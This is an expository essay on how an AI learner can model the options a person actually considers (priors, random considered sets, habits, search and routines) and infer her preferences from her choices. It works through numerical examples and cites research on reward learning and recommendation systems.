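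She will keep looking only if she already has some idea of how good an option she might find. Ortega and colleagues include this as an *aspiration level*, which they typically set to the highest value anyone could attain. If she instead aspires only to something as good as the familiar action, she accepts whatever she draws first and takes the better action 10 per cent of the time. The formula therefore suits a person who can tell that her first idea is poor, such as a chess player who sees that a move loses a piece. It suits the peanut shopper badly, because she can't tell from the flashy packet that there is a cheaper one on the lower shelf.

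The choice between these models greatly affects what the learner infers from behaviour. Suppose it sees the person take an action 9.9 per cent of the time and the familiar alternative otherwise, and β is 1. If it applies the Boltzmann choice model to both actions, it concludes that the rare action is worth 2.2 less than the familiar one. If it assumes a prior of 0.1 for the rare action, it concludes that the two are worth about the same. If it assumes that she considers the rare action 10 per cent of the time, it concludes that the rare action is worth 4.6 more, because she takes it almost every time she thinks of it. This last estimate would fall to 2.9 if she took the action 9.5 per cent of the time, so the learner can be fairly sure that she prefers the action but not by how much.

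An observer can try to tell the models apart by making the rare action much more valuable. If the person soon takes it most of the time, the prior model fits better than a random set with fixed consideration probabilities. However, the higher value may also make her think harder, which would raise those probabilities. Mentioning the action to her is a cleaner test. In the random-set example, where the advantage is 5, she would then take it about 99 per cent of the time. The prior model makes no prediction until the modeller decides how a reminder changes the prior.

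The modeller also needs a way to estimate the prior. In a single situation, a low prior and a low value have the same effect on choice, so the learner can't separate them. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (Grau-Moya and Braun, 2015) explains that an agent who faces several environments has a best prior, and that finding it is equivalent to a known problem in data compression. The best prior is the agent's own average behaviour across those environments. A modeller can find it by guessing a prior, working out what the agent would do in each environment, averaging the results to get a new prior, and repeating until the prior stops changing. A learner that has watched someone in many situations can therefore estimate her prior from how often she takes each action overall, if it assumes that her habits are well adapted to her life.

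### Habit some of the time

Another way to include habit is to suppose that a person sometimes acts on it without comparing anything and otherwise chooses deliberately. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use this model in a proposal for AI systems that would increase people's power, meaning roughly the number of different goals they are able to attain. Such a system would not try to guess anyone's actual goals, but it would have to predict what a person would do if she had each possible goal. Their formula is

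$$\pi_h(a) = \nu\, \pi^0_h(a) + (1-\nu)\, \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, v(a'))}$$

where ν is the chance that the person follows a default policy π⁰ made up of habits and social norms.

Both models use a default, but this one behaves like a random considered set. The person considers only her habitual action with probability ν, and every action otherwise. If ν is 0.9, the probability that she chooses an action that is never habitual can't exceed 10 per cent, however good that action becomes. Heitzig and Potham allow ν to depend on the situation and the goal, so a modeller could lower ν when more is at stake.

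When the person does deliberate, she considers every option, which gives odd results when there are many. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider a robot that decides how many options to offer someone who follows the Boltzmann choice model. If β is 3 and only one of 1,000 options serves her goal, she picks it about 2 per cent of the time, because each of the other 999 has a small chance of being chosen by mistake. With their preferred setting for how much reliability matters, the robot would offer about 19 options. Someone who never thinks of most of the 1,000 options would avoid most of these mistakes.

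Heitzig and Potham chose the mixture mainly for its effect on the robot and did not test it against human behaviour. For example, if β can vary with the situation, the robot has a reason to bring about situations in which people choose more carefully. In the 2026 paper, the mixture appears in an appendix as one example, and the main theory can use any model of how people pursue their goals.

### Thinking of more options as an action

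None of these formulas includes a decision to keep thinking, and in the prior model the omission is deliberate. According to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), a person whose planning is cut short appears to an observer to be trading value against the cost of information, but she does not reason about that cost herself.

Halpern and colleagues do include the decision. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent who moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards, but suppose that the agent knows only some of the actions available in each state. In every state she can also *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action she didn't know about. *D*(*j*, *t*) is the probability that her *t*-th attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, when *j* actions remain undiscovered.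 She receives a reward *R*⁺ if she finds an action and a smaller reward *R*⁻ if she doesn't. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking, and *R*⁻ represents the time lost on the clock.

If *K* is the set of actions she knows and *V* is the value of carrying on from there, the value of one more attempt is

$$D\,\big[R^{+} + V(K \cup \{a_{\text{new}}\})\big] + (1-D)\,\big[R^{-} + V(K)\big]$$

Suppose Sally, the student looking for lunch, has thought of a restaurant worth 3 to her. Each extra minute of thought lowers her payoff by 0.5, and she thinks the next minute has a 30 per cent chance of finding a restaurant worth 5. The expected gain is 0.6, so she keeps thinking. If she finds nothing and now puts the chance at 20 per cent, the expected gain is only 0.4, so she stops and picks the restaurant she has. If lunch had mattered twice as much to her, the expected gain would have been 0.8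 and she would have kept thinking. A learner that observes how long she searched therefore gets evidence about how much she cares about lunch, which a model with a fixed list of options can't provide.

How *D* changes as attempts fail depends on what the person is looking for. Halpern and colleagues give the example of someone hunting for the power button on a new phone. Each spot she rules out makes the next one more promising, so *D* rises. Someone looking for a mathematical proof becomes discouraged, and *D* falls. If someone is trying actions at random, *D* stays the same.

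If *D* falls quickly enough, she may never find the action even if she searches forever. In one of their examples, the agent knows that exactly one action is missing, that it is better than the one she has, and what it would pay. Her chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. The chance that she still hasn't found it after *t* attempts is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right) = \frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

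which is always more than one half. If the chances were instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of failure would be 1/(*t*+1), which is down to 1 per cent after 99 attempts. Halpern and colleagues prove that this difference is general. When the sum of *D*(1, *t*) over all attempts is infinite, an agent can learn to act almost as well as if she had known every action from the start. When the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this.

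An observer of many people in the first of these situations would see fewer than half take the better action, even if they all wanted it equally and never stopped looking. The example also fits Armstrong and his cancer cure.

The search model comes closest to what Armstrong asked for because it includes both effort and surprise. It also needs the most information, since the modeller has to supply the cost of thinking, the chance of success and the person's own beliefs about what she might find. Halpern and colleagues studied when an agent can learn to act well in the long run, and they didn't fit their model to human choices. The finding that people tend to stop searching once they have a good idea supports the general approach, but it doesn't show how *D* behaves for dinners or jobs.

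### Matching the model to the data

A fixed list works best when the learner has a good record of the options the person saw, as with a short menu on a screen. Even then, giving actions outside the list a small probability is worthwhile, because otherwise one surprising choice could make inference impossible.

When the data are choices by many people from different menus, a random set is more suitable. Aguiar and colleagues show that an analyst who assumes a rule for how people form considered sets can recover the probability of each set if the menus include every combination of options, plus a default that takes no effort to consider. If some people consider the whole menu, the analyst can also learn as much about preferences as if everyone did. Data from outside the lab rarely have this much variation, and the menus people face may be related to what they like. A model that fits a few menus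 may also fail on the ones nobody observed. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) offers a test that needs only some of the menus and no specific rule for how people form their sets. The test assumes that preferences stay stable across menus and that removing an option never makes people less likely to consider a set that didn't contain it.

A random set is also the better choice when the data include reports of what came to mind, because these are direct, if imperfect, evidence about π(*C*), and the prior model cannot use them. The prior model is more useful for a long record of one person acting in many situations, with no menus and too many feasible actions to list. Her overall habits then supply the prior, and how she departs from them in particular situations shows what she values.

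The search model needs data on the search itself, such as how long the person thought, what she looked up and when she stopped. A learner that sees only her final choice can't tell whether she stopped because thinking took a lot of effort, because she had little hope of finding anything better, or because she didn't much care.

Often a learner has only a record of one person's choices in one kind of situation, and several of these models fit it equally well. The learner can then infer the person's preferences under each plausible model and rely only on the conclusions they share. For example, the prior model and the random-set model lead to different estimates of how much she likes the action she took 9.9 per cent of the time, but neither gives the learner reason to think she dislikes it.

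## Working out which policies remain possible

Getting most of what people want takes several decisions, and a person who never thinks of an action cannot choose any plan that requires it. A modeller therefore needs to know how a restricted action set limits whole policies as well as single choices.

A deterministic policy names one action for each situation, so the number of possible policies is the product of the number of actions available in each situation. Ten situations with 100 feasible actions each allow 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, policies. If the person considers only three actions in each, she has 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Even a mild restriction can rule out most policies. Someone who considers 90 of the 100 actions in each situation keeps 35 per cent of the policies over ten situations and about half of one per cent over fifty.

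Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, use the same idea to reduce what an artificial agent has to learn. They say that one action per state leaves only one policy, and that a smaller collection of actions never allows more policies than a larger one. The second claim holds if the smaller collection is part of the larger one, but it can fail if the collections are compared only by their total number of actions. With two states, six actions in one and one in the other make seven actions and six policies, while three in each make six actions and nine policies.

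A count of the remaining policies also doesn't measure how good they are, and many of them differ only in situations the person will never reach.

### The best of what is left

To find the best remaining policy, a modeller doesn't have to list them all. The Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning over many steps, defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. For a person with a considered set *C*(*s*) in each state *s*, the modeller takes the maximum over that set instead of over every feasible action:

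$$V_C(s) = \max_{a \in C(s)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_C(s') \Big]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *P* is the probability that the action leads to each next state *s'*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The right side also uses *V_C* because the person will still overlook options at later steps.

The equation holds if the considered set depends only on the present state. Suppose someone pointed out the cheap peanuts to the shopper last week. The shelves and her money are the same as before, but her considered set is larger. A modeller who describes her state by the shelves and the money alone would give the same value to two different situations. The modeller can fix this by adding to the state whatever the set depends on, in this case whether anyone has told her about the peanuts. This can greatly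 increase the number of states, because each original state splits into one for each set of actions she might know about.

There is a cheaper method when the set varies by chance. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, study systems whose available actions change from one visit to the next, such as an advertising system in which some advertisers have run out of budget. Their sets contain what is feasible, not what someone thinks of, but the mathematics carries over to a person if what comes to mind depends only on her present state and on luck. The modeller then averages over the possible sets:

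$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[ \max_{a \in C} \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big) \Big]$$

Because the agent chooses after she finds out which actions have come to mind, a state's value is the average, over the possible sets of available actions, of the value of the best action in each set. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the best policy is then a ranked list for each state, from which she takes the first available action. This works because the value of taking an action does not depend on which others were available. With twenty actions, one ranking replaces separate instructions for about a million possible sets. The ranking would fail for someone who is more likely to miss an action tomorrow if she missed it today.

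Random sets don't rule out any policy built from actions she sometimes thinks of, but they make long plans unlikely. If a plan has five steps and she has an independent 50 per cent chance of thinking of each step when it's needed, she will complete the plan about 3 per cent of the time.

Her choices also depend on whether she foresees her own lapses. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5, or move to a second state, also for 0.5. It always returns from the second state, earning 1 if a certain action is available and nothing otherwise. If the action is available one time in five, an agent that plans as if it were always available keeps going back and forth and averages 0.35 per step. An agent that allows for its absence stays put and gets 0.5 per step. Similarly, a student who visits her tutor but remembers to ask her question only one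 time in five might do better to stay at home with the textbook. A student who foresees this and one who doesn't would forget equally often but follow different policies, so a modeller has to decide which to assume.

The restricted equation also leaves out the computation needed to compare actions within the set. Christopher King (2025), in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, argues that when computation is limited, the best policy may not pick the best action in every state. In his example, the task is to guess a fact about the input to a scrambling function from its output. Each output has a correct guess, but no policy a real computer could run would find it, so the best policy is to guess the average every time. His point applies to considered sets when situations share limited attention. If a person can keep only twenty actions in mind across ten situations,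 adding one to Monday's set means removing one from another day's. The modeller can use the equation to value any particular allocation, but can't find the best allocation by choosing each state's set separately.

Finally, the equation requires a list of later states. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can accurately model in full, and connects them with Joseph Schumpeter's account of entrepreneurship. Someone founding a company can't work out the value of selling products that nobody has invented, so she has to cut the tree off somewhere and assign rough values to the points where it ends.

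### What a missing action costs

Let *V*\*(*s*) be the value of state *s* to someone who considers every feasible action, and let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* there and choosing perfectly afterwards. Suppose every considered set contains an action whose *Q*\* is within ε of *V*\*. The person could follow the policy π that always takes the best such action. If δ(*s*) is how far this action falls short in state *s*, her total loss is

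$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \delta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,\big[V^*(s') - V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The first term is what she loses now, and the second is what she loses later. Let *L* be the largest total loss from any state. Since δ(*s*) is never more than ε, *L* ≤ ε + γ*L*, and therefore

$$L \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The policy that solves the restricted equation is at least as good as π, so the same limit applies to its loss. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10, which is the sum of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. A person who falls short by exactly 1 at every step, forever, loses the full 10. With γ = 0.99 the limit rises to 100, so small gaps in what she considers can matter more when future rewards have more weight.

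Researchers in AI planning have proved similar results for agents that choose among *options*, actions that may last several steps. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives four conditions, each of which guarantees that a set of options combined with a simplified description of the states still allows nearly optimal behaviour. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) bounds the loss from carrying out one option and divides that bound by 1 − γ to bound the loss for the whole policy, as in the derivation above.

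The bound is useful only if ε is small everywhere, since a single large gap makes it too loose. Suppose a tenant gets an eviction notice. She must send a form to the court in the first week, or she loses the case automatically. She then has nine more weeks to gather papers, find a lawyer and attend the hearing. Keeping her home is worth 100 to her and losing it is worth 0. Each week she has 100 feasible actions, and she considers all of them except sending the form.

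She considers 999 of her 1,000 actions, and 99 per cent of her policies remain possible, but she loses her home under every one of those policies. A neighbour in the same position thinks of only three things to do each week, or 3 per cent of his actions, but he loses nothing because they include sending the form and the right next steps. The share of actions a person considers is therefore a very poor guide to how much the restriction harms them.

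The gap δ has to be measured with *Q*\*, which includes what the form makes possible later. Comparing immediate rewards would miss the tenant's loss, because filling in the form is dull and brings no benefit that week. Her δ is 100 in the first week and zero afterwards. Applying the loss formula repeatedly shows that her total loss is the expected discounted sum of these gaps along the path she follows. A modeller who wants to know whether a restriction matters should therefore look for large gaps in situations the person is likely to reach. But past success can't bring to mind an action that matters once in a lifetime, because the person has never taken it.

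### Choosing a whole routine

So far the person has been free to reconsider at every step. If she chooses among whole routines instead, some policies can become unavailable to her even though she knows every action in them.

Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences, and reinforcement learning*, propose that habits are sequences of actions that run from start to finish regardless of what happens along the way. They later gave the example of someone who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. She compares the restaurants, but walks to the crossing, looks left and crosses without treating any of these as a decision. If she is visiting a country where traffic comes from the right, this routine is dangerous, even though she could look right and would say so if asked.

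On each trial of a task in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013), people pressed one of two keys, which brought up one of two slot machines, and then pressed one of the same two keys to play. Someone who looks at the machine before playing has eight possible plans, because she can choose either first press and a separate second press for each machine. Someone who follows a routine, choosing both presses in advance, has only four. The missing plans are those in which the second press depends on the machine. Removing single actions from her considered set can't represent this restriction, since both keys remain in use at both steps. The modeller has to treat each routine as one long action and apply the Bellman equation only where routines end.

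In this task, the first key brought up its usual machine 70 per cent of the time, and each second press paid out with probability 0.7 or 0.2. Suppose the good key differs between the two machines. A person who looks at which machine has come up before choosing the second key wins 70 per cent of the time. If she commits in advance to the key that suits the usual machine, she wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 55 per cent of the time.

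Giving up that 15 per cent can still be worthwhile, because the routine is faster. Dezfouli and Balleine's rule is that two actions join into a sequence when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') - Q(s',a')\big] < \bar{R}\,\tau$$

The left side is the expected loss from taking *a'* second whatever state *s'* turns up. On the right, τ is the time saved by not stopping to decide, and *R̄* is the reward the agent usually earns per unit of time. For example, a rat might press a lever and, half the time, end up in a state where its usual next action earns one drop of juice instead of two. The expected loss is half a drop. If the rat normally earns a drop every five seconds, the sequence has to save more than two and a half seconds to be worth forming. When rewards come faster, a smaller saving is enough.

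Once a sequence has formed, the agent runs it without comparing its steps with the alternatives, so it doesn't update its estimate of how much it loses by following the sequence. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that an agent could be stuck with a poor sequence for a long time, and that sequences should therefore form only after plenty of experience. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes the outcomes of steps inside a sequence as "invisible to the decision-maker".

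Animals can get stuck in this way. Dezfouli and Balleine describe rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar water. The experimenters then changed the rules so that each press delayed the next delivery by ten seconds. Rats that had earned 120 deliveries in training pressed less, but rats that had earned 360 pressed about as much as a comparison group whose presses had no effect. In another experiment, monkeys learned to push three buttons in a fixed order. When the researchers moved the third target, the monkeys still pushed the old button on the first trial, and sometimes on the second.

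The evidence in people comes from the slot machine experiment, in which fifteen people each completed 270 trials. When a different machine came up from the one before, people who had just won and pressed the same first key again tended to repeat the second press too, even though it had paid off on the other machine. Neither winning nor repeating the first press had this effect alone. This would be expected if people were repeating a pair of presses as a unit.

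Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, changed the rewards to distinguish action sequences from cached values of single actions, and found that people use both. A model with only action sequences would therefore miss part of what makes behaviour habitual.

People can also interrupt a routine. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, had 60 people practise a repeating sequence of twelve key presses over two days, with 600 milliseconds for each press. Occasionally two targets appeared, and people could choose the one more likely to give a reward. They held back the practised press when it conflicted with the better target and used it when it matched. A fixed sequence is therefore too rigid a model of their behaviour, and a small chance of breaking off at each step would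 be more realistic. With a 5 per cent chance at each step, a person would interrupt about 40 per cent of ten-step routines.

It can also be unclear where a routine begins and ends. According to *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* (2023), accounts based on sequences are hard to apply when an animal acts freely and there are no separate trials. Much of a person's day is like this too. Still, some use of routines is probably unavoidable. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) argue in *Habits as action sequences* that planning would not work in real life without routines, although they make it less flexible.

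### How a habit keeps alternatives out

Choosing an action can also change what the person considers next time. Zhang, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems*, use an equation in which an action's accessibility *A* rises when a person performs it and otherwise fades. Leaving out a further term for reminders, it is

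$$A_{t+1} = A_t - d\,A_t + g\,(1 - A_t)\,B_t$$

where *B* is 1 if she performs the action at time *t* and 0 if she doesn't, *d* is the rate of fading and *g* is the gain from performing it.

Suppose a woman's accessibility for a short route to work is 0.75, and that this is also her chance of thinking of it on a given morning. She takes it if she thinks of it and drives the long way if she doesn't. Let *d* be 0.1 and *g* be 0.3. Roadworks then close the short route for twenty working days. When it reopens, she has only a 9 per cent chance of thinking of it, and this chance falls further every morning she drives the long way. If nothing reminds her, there is a 39 per cent chance that she will never think of it again. This resembles the search whose odds of success fall so quickly that it might never succeed, even if it went on forever. If she does think of the short route and take it, her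 chance of thinking of it the next morning rises to 35 per cent.

Two people with the same wants and the same roads can therefore settle into different policies because of something that happened months ago. The state in the restricted Bellman equation must now include the accessibility of each route as well as the roads and the time of day, because today's drive affects tomorrow's considered set.

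The strength of this effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict whether people would brush their teeth, in two studies with 36 and 75 participants. A model that computed the strength of each person's habit was right 68.6 and 76.1 per cent of the time, but models that used only past behaviour did just as well. *The Law of Recency* proposes that doing something once in a situation makes a person likelier to do it there again, even without a reward. But in the experiments in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, extra practice made responses feel more automatic to people without making them measurably more habitual. One explanation is that such habits take weeks or months to build. Wagner and colleagues found that models in which habits grow with repetition fitted their data best, but they gave people thousands of trials. The fading and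 gain rates in the example above are illustrative, and a modeller would need to estimate them for each behaviour.

### When a shorter list is better

If comparing actions took no time or effort and the person made no mistakes, considering another action could never make her worse off. In practice, comparing takes time, and each extra action is one more she might choose by mistake, as with the 1,000 options in Heitzig and Potham's example. A short list can therefore help her, but only if it still contains a good action.

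Khetarpal and colleagues study this trade-off using *affordances*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for what an environment lets an agent do. They give each action an intent, the result it should bring about, and keep the action only in states where it reliably brings about that result. In a grid of squares, for example, an agent that intends to move left can do so everywhere except beside the left wall. Affordances differ from a considered set because they exclude only actions that fail to achieve their intent, while a person may overlook an action that would work very well. Affordances also don't indicate what the agent wants, since a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone who doesn't want any.

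The researchers measured planning time in grids from 7 to 25 squares a side. Planning with affordances was significantly faster, especially in grids larger than 15 by 15.

They also had agents learn the effects of their actions from only 25 to 200 short sequences of random moves. The agents did best with a medium-sized collection of actions. When the collection was too small, good actions were missing, and when it was too large, the agents relied on poor estimates of what their actions would do. With more data, larger collections worked better.

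Khetarpal and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss. The part of it that comes from limited data is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \log \frac{2\,|\mathcal{AF}|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

where *n* is the amount of data, |𝒜ℱ| is the number of pairs of states and actions that remain, |Π| is the number of policies and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The logarithm greatly weakens the effect of the policy count. For the ten situations at the start of this section, going from 100 actions to three reduces the number of policies by a factor of more than 10¹⁵. But with δ at 5 per cent, the agent still needs about a third as much data to get the same value for this term.

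In these experiments, the researchers wrote the intents by hand for very simple worlds. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) describes this as unworkable for robots that handle objects on a table, and uses a language model instead to predict the effects of actions such as picking up a block.

If people resemble these agents, the best number of options to consider should grow with experience. A new nurse who can't yet judge most treatments may do better choosing among a few standard ones. An experienced nurse loses more by keeping to those few, because she could judge the others accurately.

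## Inferring preferences when the considered set is given

If a learner is given the set of actions a person considered, it can use Bayes' rule to infer what she probably wants from the action she took. The rule shifts belief towards the explanations that gave the observed behaviour a higher probability.

The learner begins with a *prior*, *P*(*r*), the probability it gives each candidate reward function *r* before it observes anything. For each candidate it then works out a *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that reward function would choose action *a* from her considered set *C*. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the *posterior*, the learner's belief after the observation:

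$$P(r \mid a, C) = \frac{P(r)\,P(a \mid r, C)}{\sum_{r'} P(r')\,P(a \mid r', C)}$$

The considered set *C* affects only the likelihood. Under the Boltzmann choice model, her action is evidence only of how she values it relative to the other actions in *C*.

### The set behind each kind of feedback

People can tell a robot what they want in many ways besides demonstrating it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot can interpret most of them as a choice from a set of options. To do this, the robot needs to know what the options were and what each would mean for its own behaviour. The sentence "avoid the rug", for example, has no reward of its own, so the robot has to translate it into something that does, namely the routes that don't cross the rug.

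The set is *explicit* when someone shows the person her options, for example two routes a robot might take, and asks which is better. It is *implicit* when she demonstrates a task, because nobody has listed the other demonstrations she could have given. Researchers usually assume that she chose from every route the robot could follow. Jeon and his co-authors describe a trade-off in which an implicit set lets the person search through far more options than anyone could show her, but the robot may be wrong about what those options were.

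Some implicit sets are very small. When someone switches a robot off, Jeon and colleagues assume she chose between switching it off and doing nothing, so the robot can infer that she preferred stopping it to letting it do whatever it was about to do. If she leaves it running, the robot can infer that she preferred that it carry on. But it can't infer this from a visitor who leaves it running because he doesn't know there is a switch.

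Instructions work in a similar way. A robot could obey "do not go into the water" by standing still, but if the person had wanted it to stand still, she would presumably have told it to. This inference is sound only if she thought of giving that instruction. A robot can also learn from the state of a room. If a spotless carpet lies beside a worn path, people have probably been avoiding the carpet on purpose, unless it never occurred to them to walk that way.

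Jeon and colleagues also suggest that a robot could learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. If someone switches the robot off when they could have corrected its movement, perhaps a correction would not have been enough. This inference also requires assuming which kinds of feedback the person considered, so a new user who knows only about the off switch would mislead the robot.

Giving people an explicit set of options makes it safer to assume they considered all of them, but doesn't guarantee it. In the experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, some people overlooked options even though they saw the complete menu.

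When β is very large, each choice constrains the reward function, because the chosen option must be worth at least as much to the person as every other option in the set. If the assumed set contains an option she never considered, the learner adds a constraint that may be false and can rule out her true reward function.

### The peanuts in numbers

Freedman and colleagues' peanut shopper is easier to follow over many purchases if she has to buy nuts each time. Suppose she either wants value or likes packaging, and the learner thinks these equally likely. The flashy packet is worth 1 to her in both cases, while the plain one is worth 2 if she wants value and 0 if she likes packaging. Let β be 1 again. She buys the flashy packet.

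If the shopper considered both packets, the probability that she would buy the flashy one is *e* / (*e* + *e*²), or 0.27, if she wants value, and *e* / (*e* + 1), or 0.73, if she likes packaging. Because the prior is even, the posterior probability that she likes packaging is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73 per cent. If she considered only the flashy packet, she would have bought it with probability 1 whichever she prefers, so the learner's estimate stays at 50 per cent.

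The conclusion still depends on the prior. The purchase multiplies the odds that she likes packaging by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. A learner that starts with a probability of only 20 per cent that she likes packaging would end up at 40 per cent, even if it correctly assumed that she had considered both packets.

### Averaging over possible sets

The learner usually doesn't know which packets she considered. If it has a probability π(*C*) for each possible set, it can average the likelihood over those sets, as the random-set model does, and then apply Bayes' rule.

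Suppose she always considers the flashy packet and has a 20 per cent chance of considering the plain one. A shopper who wants value buys the flashy packet with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 0.85. For a shopper who likes packaging, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.73, or 0.95. If she buys the flashy packet, the posterior probability that she likes packaging is 53 per cent.

The two earlier answers, 73 per cent if she saw both packets and 50 per cent if she did not, can be averaged using the probability that she saw both, given that she bought the flashy one. Shoppers who see both packets buy the plain one half the time in this example, so her purchase lowers that probability from 20 to 11 per cent. Using 20 per cent as the weight would give 55 per cent, which is slightly too high.

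When there are too many sets to go through, a learner can draw a few thousand at random from π and average over those. Sets that don't contain the action she took contribute zero to the average.

Recommendation systems face this problem whenever a user doesn't click on an item. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) criticises methods that treat every unclicked item as disliked, and proposes estimating separately whether the user saw an item and whether she would want it. *SamWalker++* (2020) describes such a model, in which a user sees an item with probability η and, if she sees it, clicks on it with probability *p*, so she clicks with probability η*p*. The model also allows a tiny chance, such as one in a thousand, that she clicks on an item the model treats as unseen.

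After she fails to click, the chance that she saw the item is

$$\frac{\eta(1-p)}{1-\eta p}$$

Suppose η is 0.5. If the system predicts a 90 per cent chance that she would click on a film she had seen listed, and she doesn't click, the chance that she saw it drops to 9 per cent. For a film with a 10 per cent chance of a click, it drops only to 47 per cent. The system therefore gives little weight to her not clicking on films it predicts she will like. This is sensible when its predictions are good, but it makes mistaken ones hard to correct.

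Multiplying the two chances also assumes that, given what the system knows about her and the item, whether she saw it is unrelated to whether she wants it. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) argues that this is rarely true. In the experiments with dinners and months, options people had valued came to mind more often, which also suggests that the two are related.

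The remedy is to let π depend on the reward function. If a shopper who wants value is more likely to check the lower shelf, and so has a 40 per cent chance of considering the plain packet instead of 20, the posterior probability that the peanut buyer likes packaging rises from 53 to 57 per cent, because overlooking the plain packet is now weak evidence that she doesn't care much about value.

### Ten packets of peanuts

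Suppose the shopper buys the flashy packet on ten visits in a row. Learners usually handle a series of choices by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues do this on the explicit condition that the observations are independent given the reward function. But if she overlooked the plain packet last week, she will probably overlook it this week too.

If what she considers is drawn afresh on every visit, the learner should average over the sets for each purchase and then multiply:

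$$\prod_{t=1}^{10} \sum_{C} \pi(C)\,P(a_t \mid r, C)$$

If instead she either always or never considers the plain packet, it should multiply the purchases within each set and then average:

$$\sum_{C} \pi(C) \prod_{t=1}^{10} P(a_t \mid r, C)$$

The table gives the posterior probability that she likes packaging under each assumption. Its last column is for a shopper who buys the plain packet on the tenth visit.

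| Does she consider the plain packet? | One flashy purchase | Ten flashy purchases | Nine flashy, then one plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% chance, drawn afresh each visit | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| 20% chance that she always does, 80% that she never does | 53% | 50% | over 99.9% |

If the considered set is drawn afresh on each visit, each of ten purchases gives the learner a little evidence about what the shopper wants, and the evidence adds up. When the set is fixed, the learner gets almost no evidence about her wants from all ten. With β at 1, even a shopper who likes packaging would sometimes buy the plain packet by mistake if she considered it, and she would have only a 4 per cent chance of never doing so in ten visits. Ten purchases without a plain packet therefore suggest that she doesn't consider it at all, and the learner's probability that she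 does falls from 20 per cent to about half of one per cent.

A larger β would not change this much. If there is an 80 per cent chance that she never considers the plain packet, then an unbroken run of flashy purchases has a probability between 0.8 and 1 whatever she wants. The run can therefore multiply the odds that she likes packaging by at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. If the learner starts from even odds, it can never put the probability that she likes packaging above 56 per cent, however many packets she buys.

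The last column looks odd because a single plain purchase makes the learner almost certain that she likes packaging. This follows if she either always or never considers the plain packet, since buying it once shows that she always considered it and so passed it over nine times. But if she first noticed the plain packet on the tenth visit, the nine earlier purchases are no evidence about whether she likes packaging, and the tenth reduces the probability that she likes packaging to 27 per cent. The learner therefore needs to know whether and when her considered set changed, as well as how likely she was to consider each option.

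Repeated choices can also depend on each other because the person is repeating an earlier decision. If the shopper compared both packets on her first visit and has bought the same one from habit ever since, the ten purchases provide only as much evidence as one, and the right answer is 73 per cent.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) model this kind of consistency in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. In their example, a commuter has taken route A four days in a row, although route B is better. Given her reward function, the standard Boltzmann choice model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because its prediction doesn't depend on her earlier choices. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that she chooses a whole policy, with probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected reward). After the four days, their model predicts route A again.

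They tested this on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. Their model predicted what people did far better than the standard model, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. However, they assumed the reward function was known, so they tested prediction rather than inference about what people want. A learner that used their model to infer wants would treat the commuter's journeys as evidence about one decision, how to get to work, and more journeys would add no evidence once her route was clear.

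Human observers also make some allowance for habit. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, told people about a man whose new office door jams if he turns the knob anticlockwise. He knows this but turns it that way anyway, trapping a colleague inside. When the knobs at his home also turned anticlockwise, 32 of 41 people put his action down to habit, eight called it an accident and one thought he had wanted to trap the colleague. A learner that ignores habit and error would have to draw that last conclusion. When the knobs at home turned the other way, only nine people chose habit and 27 chose accident.

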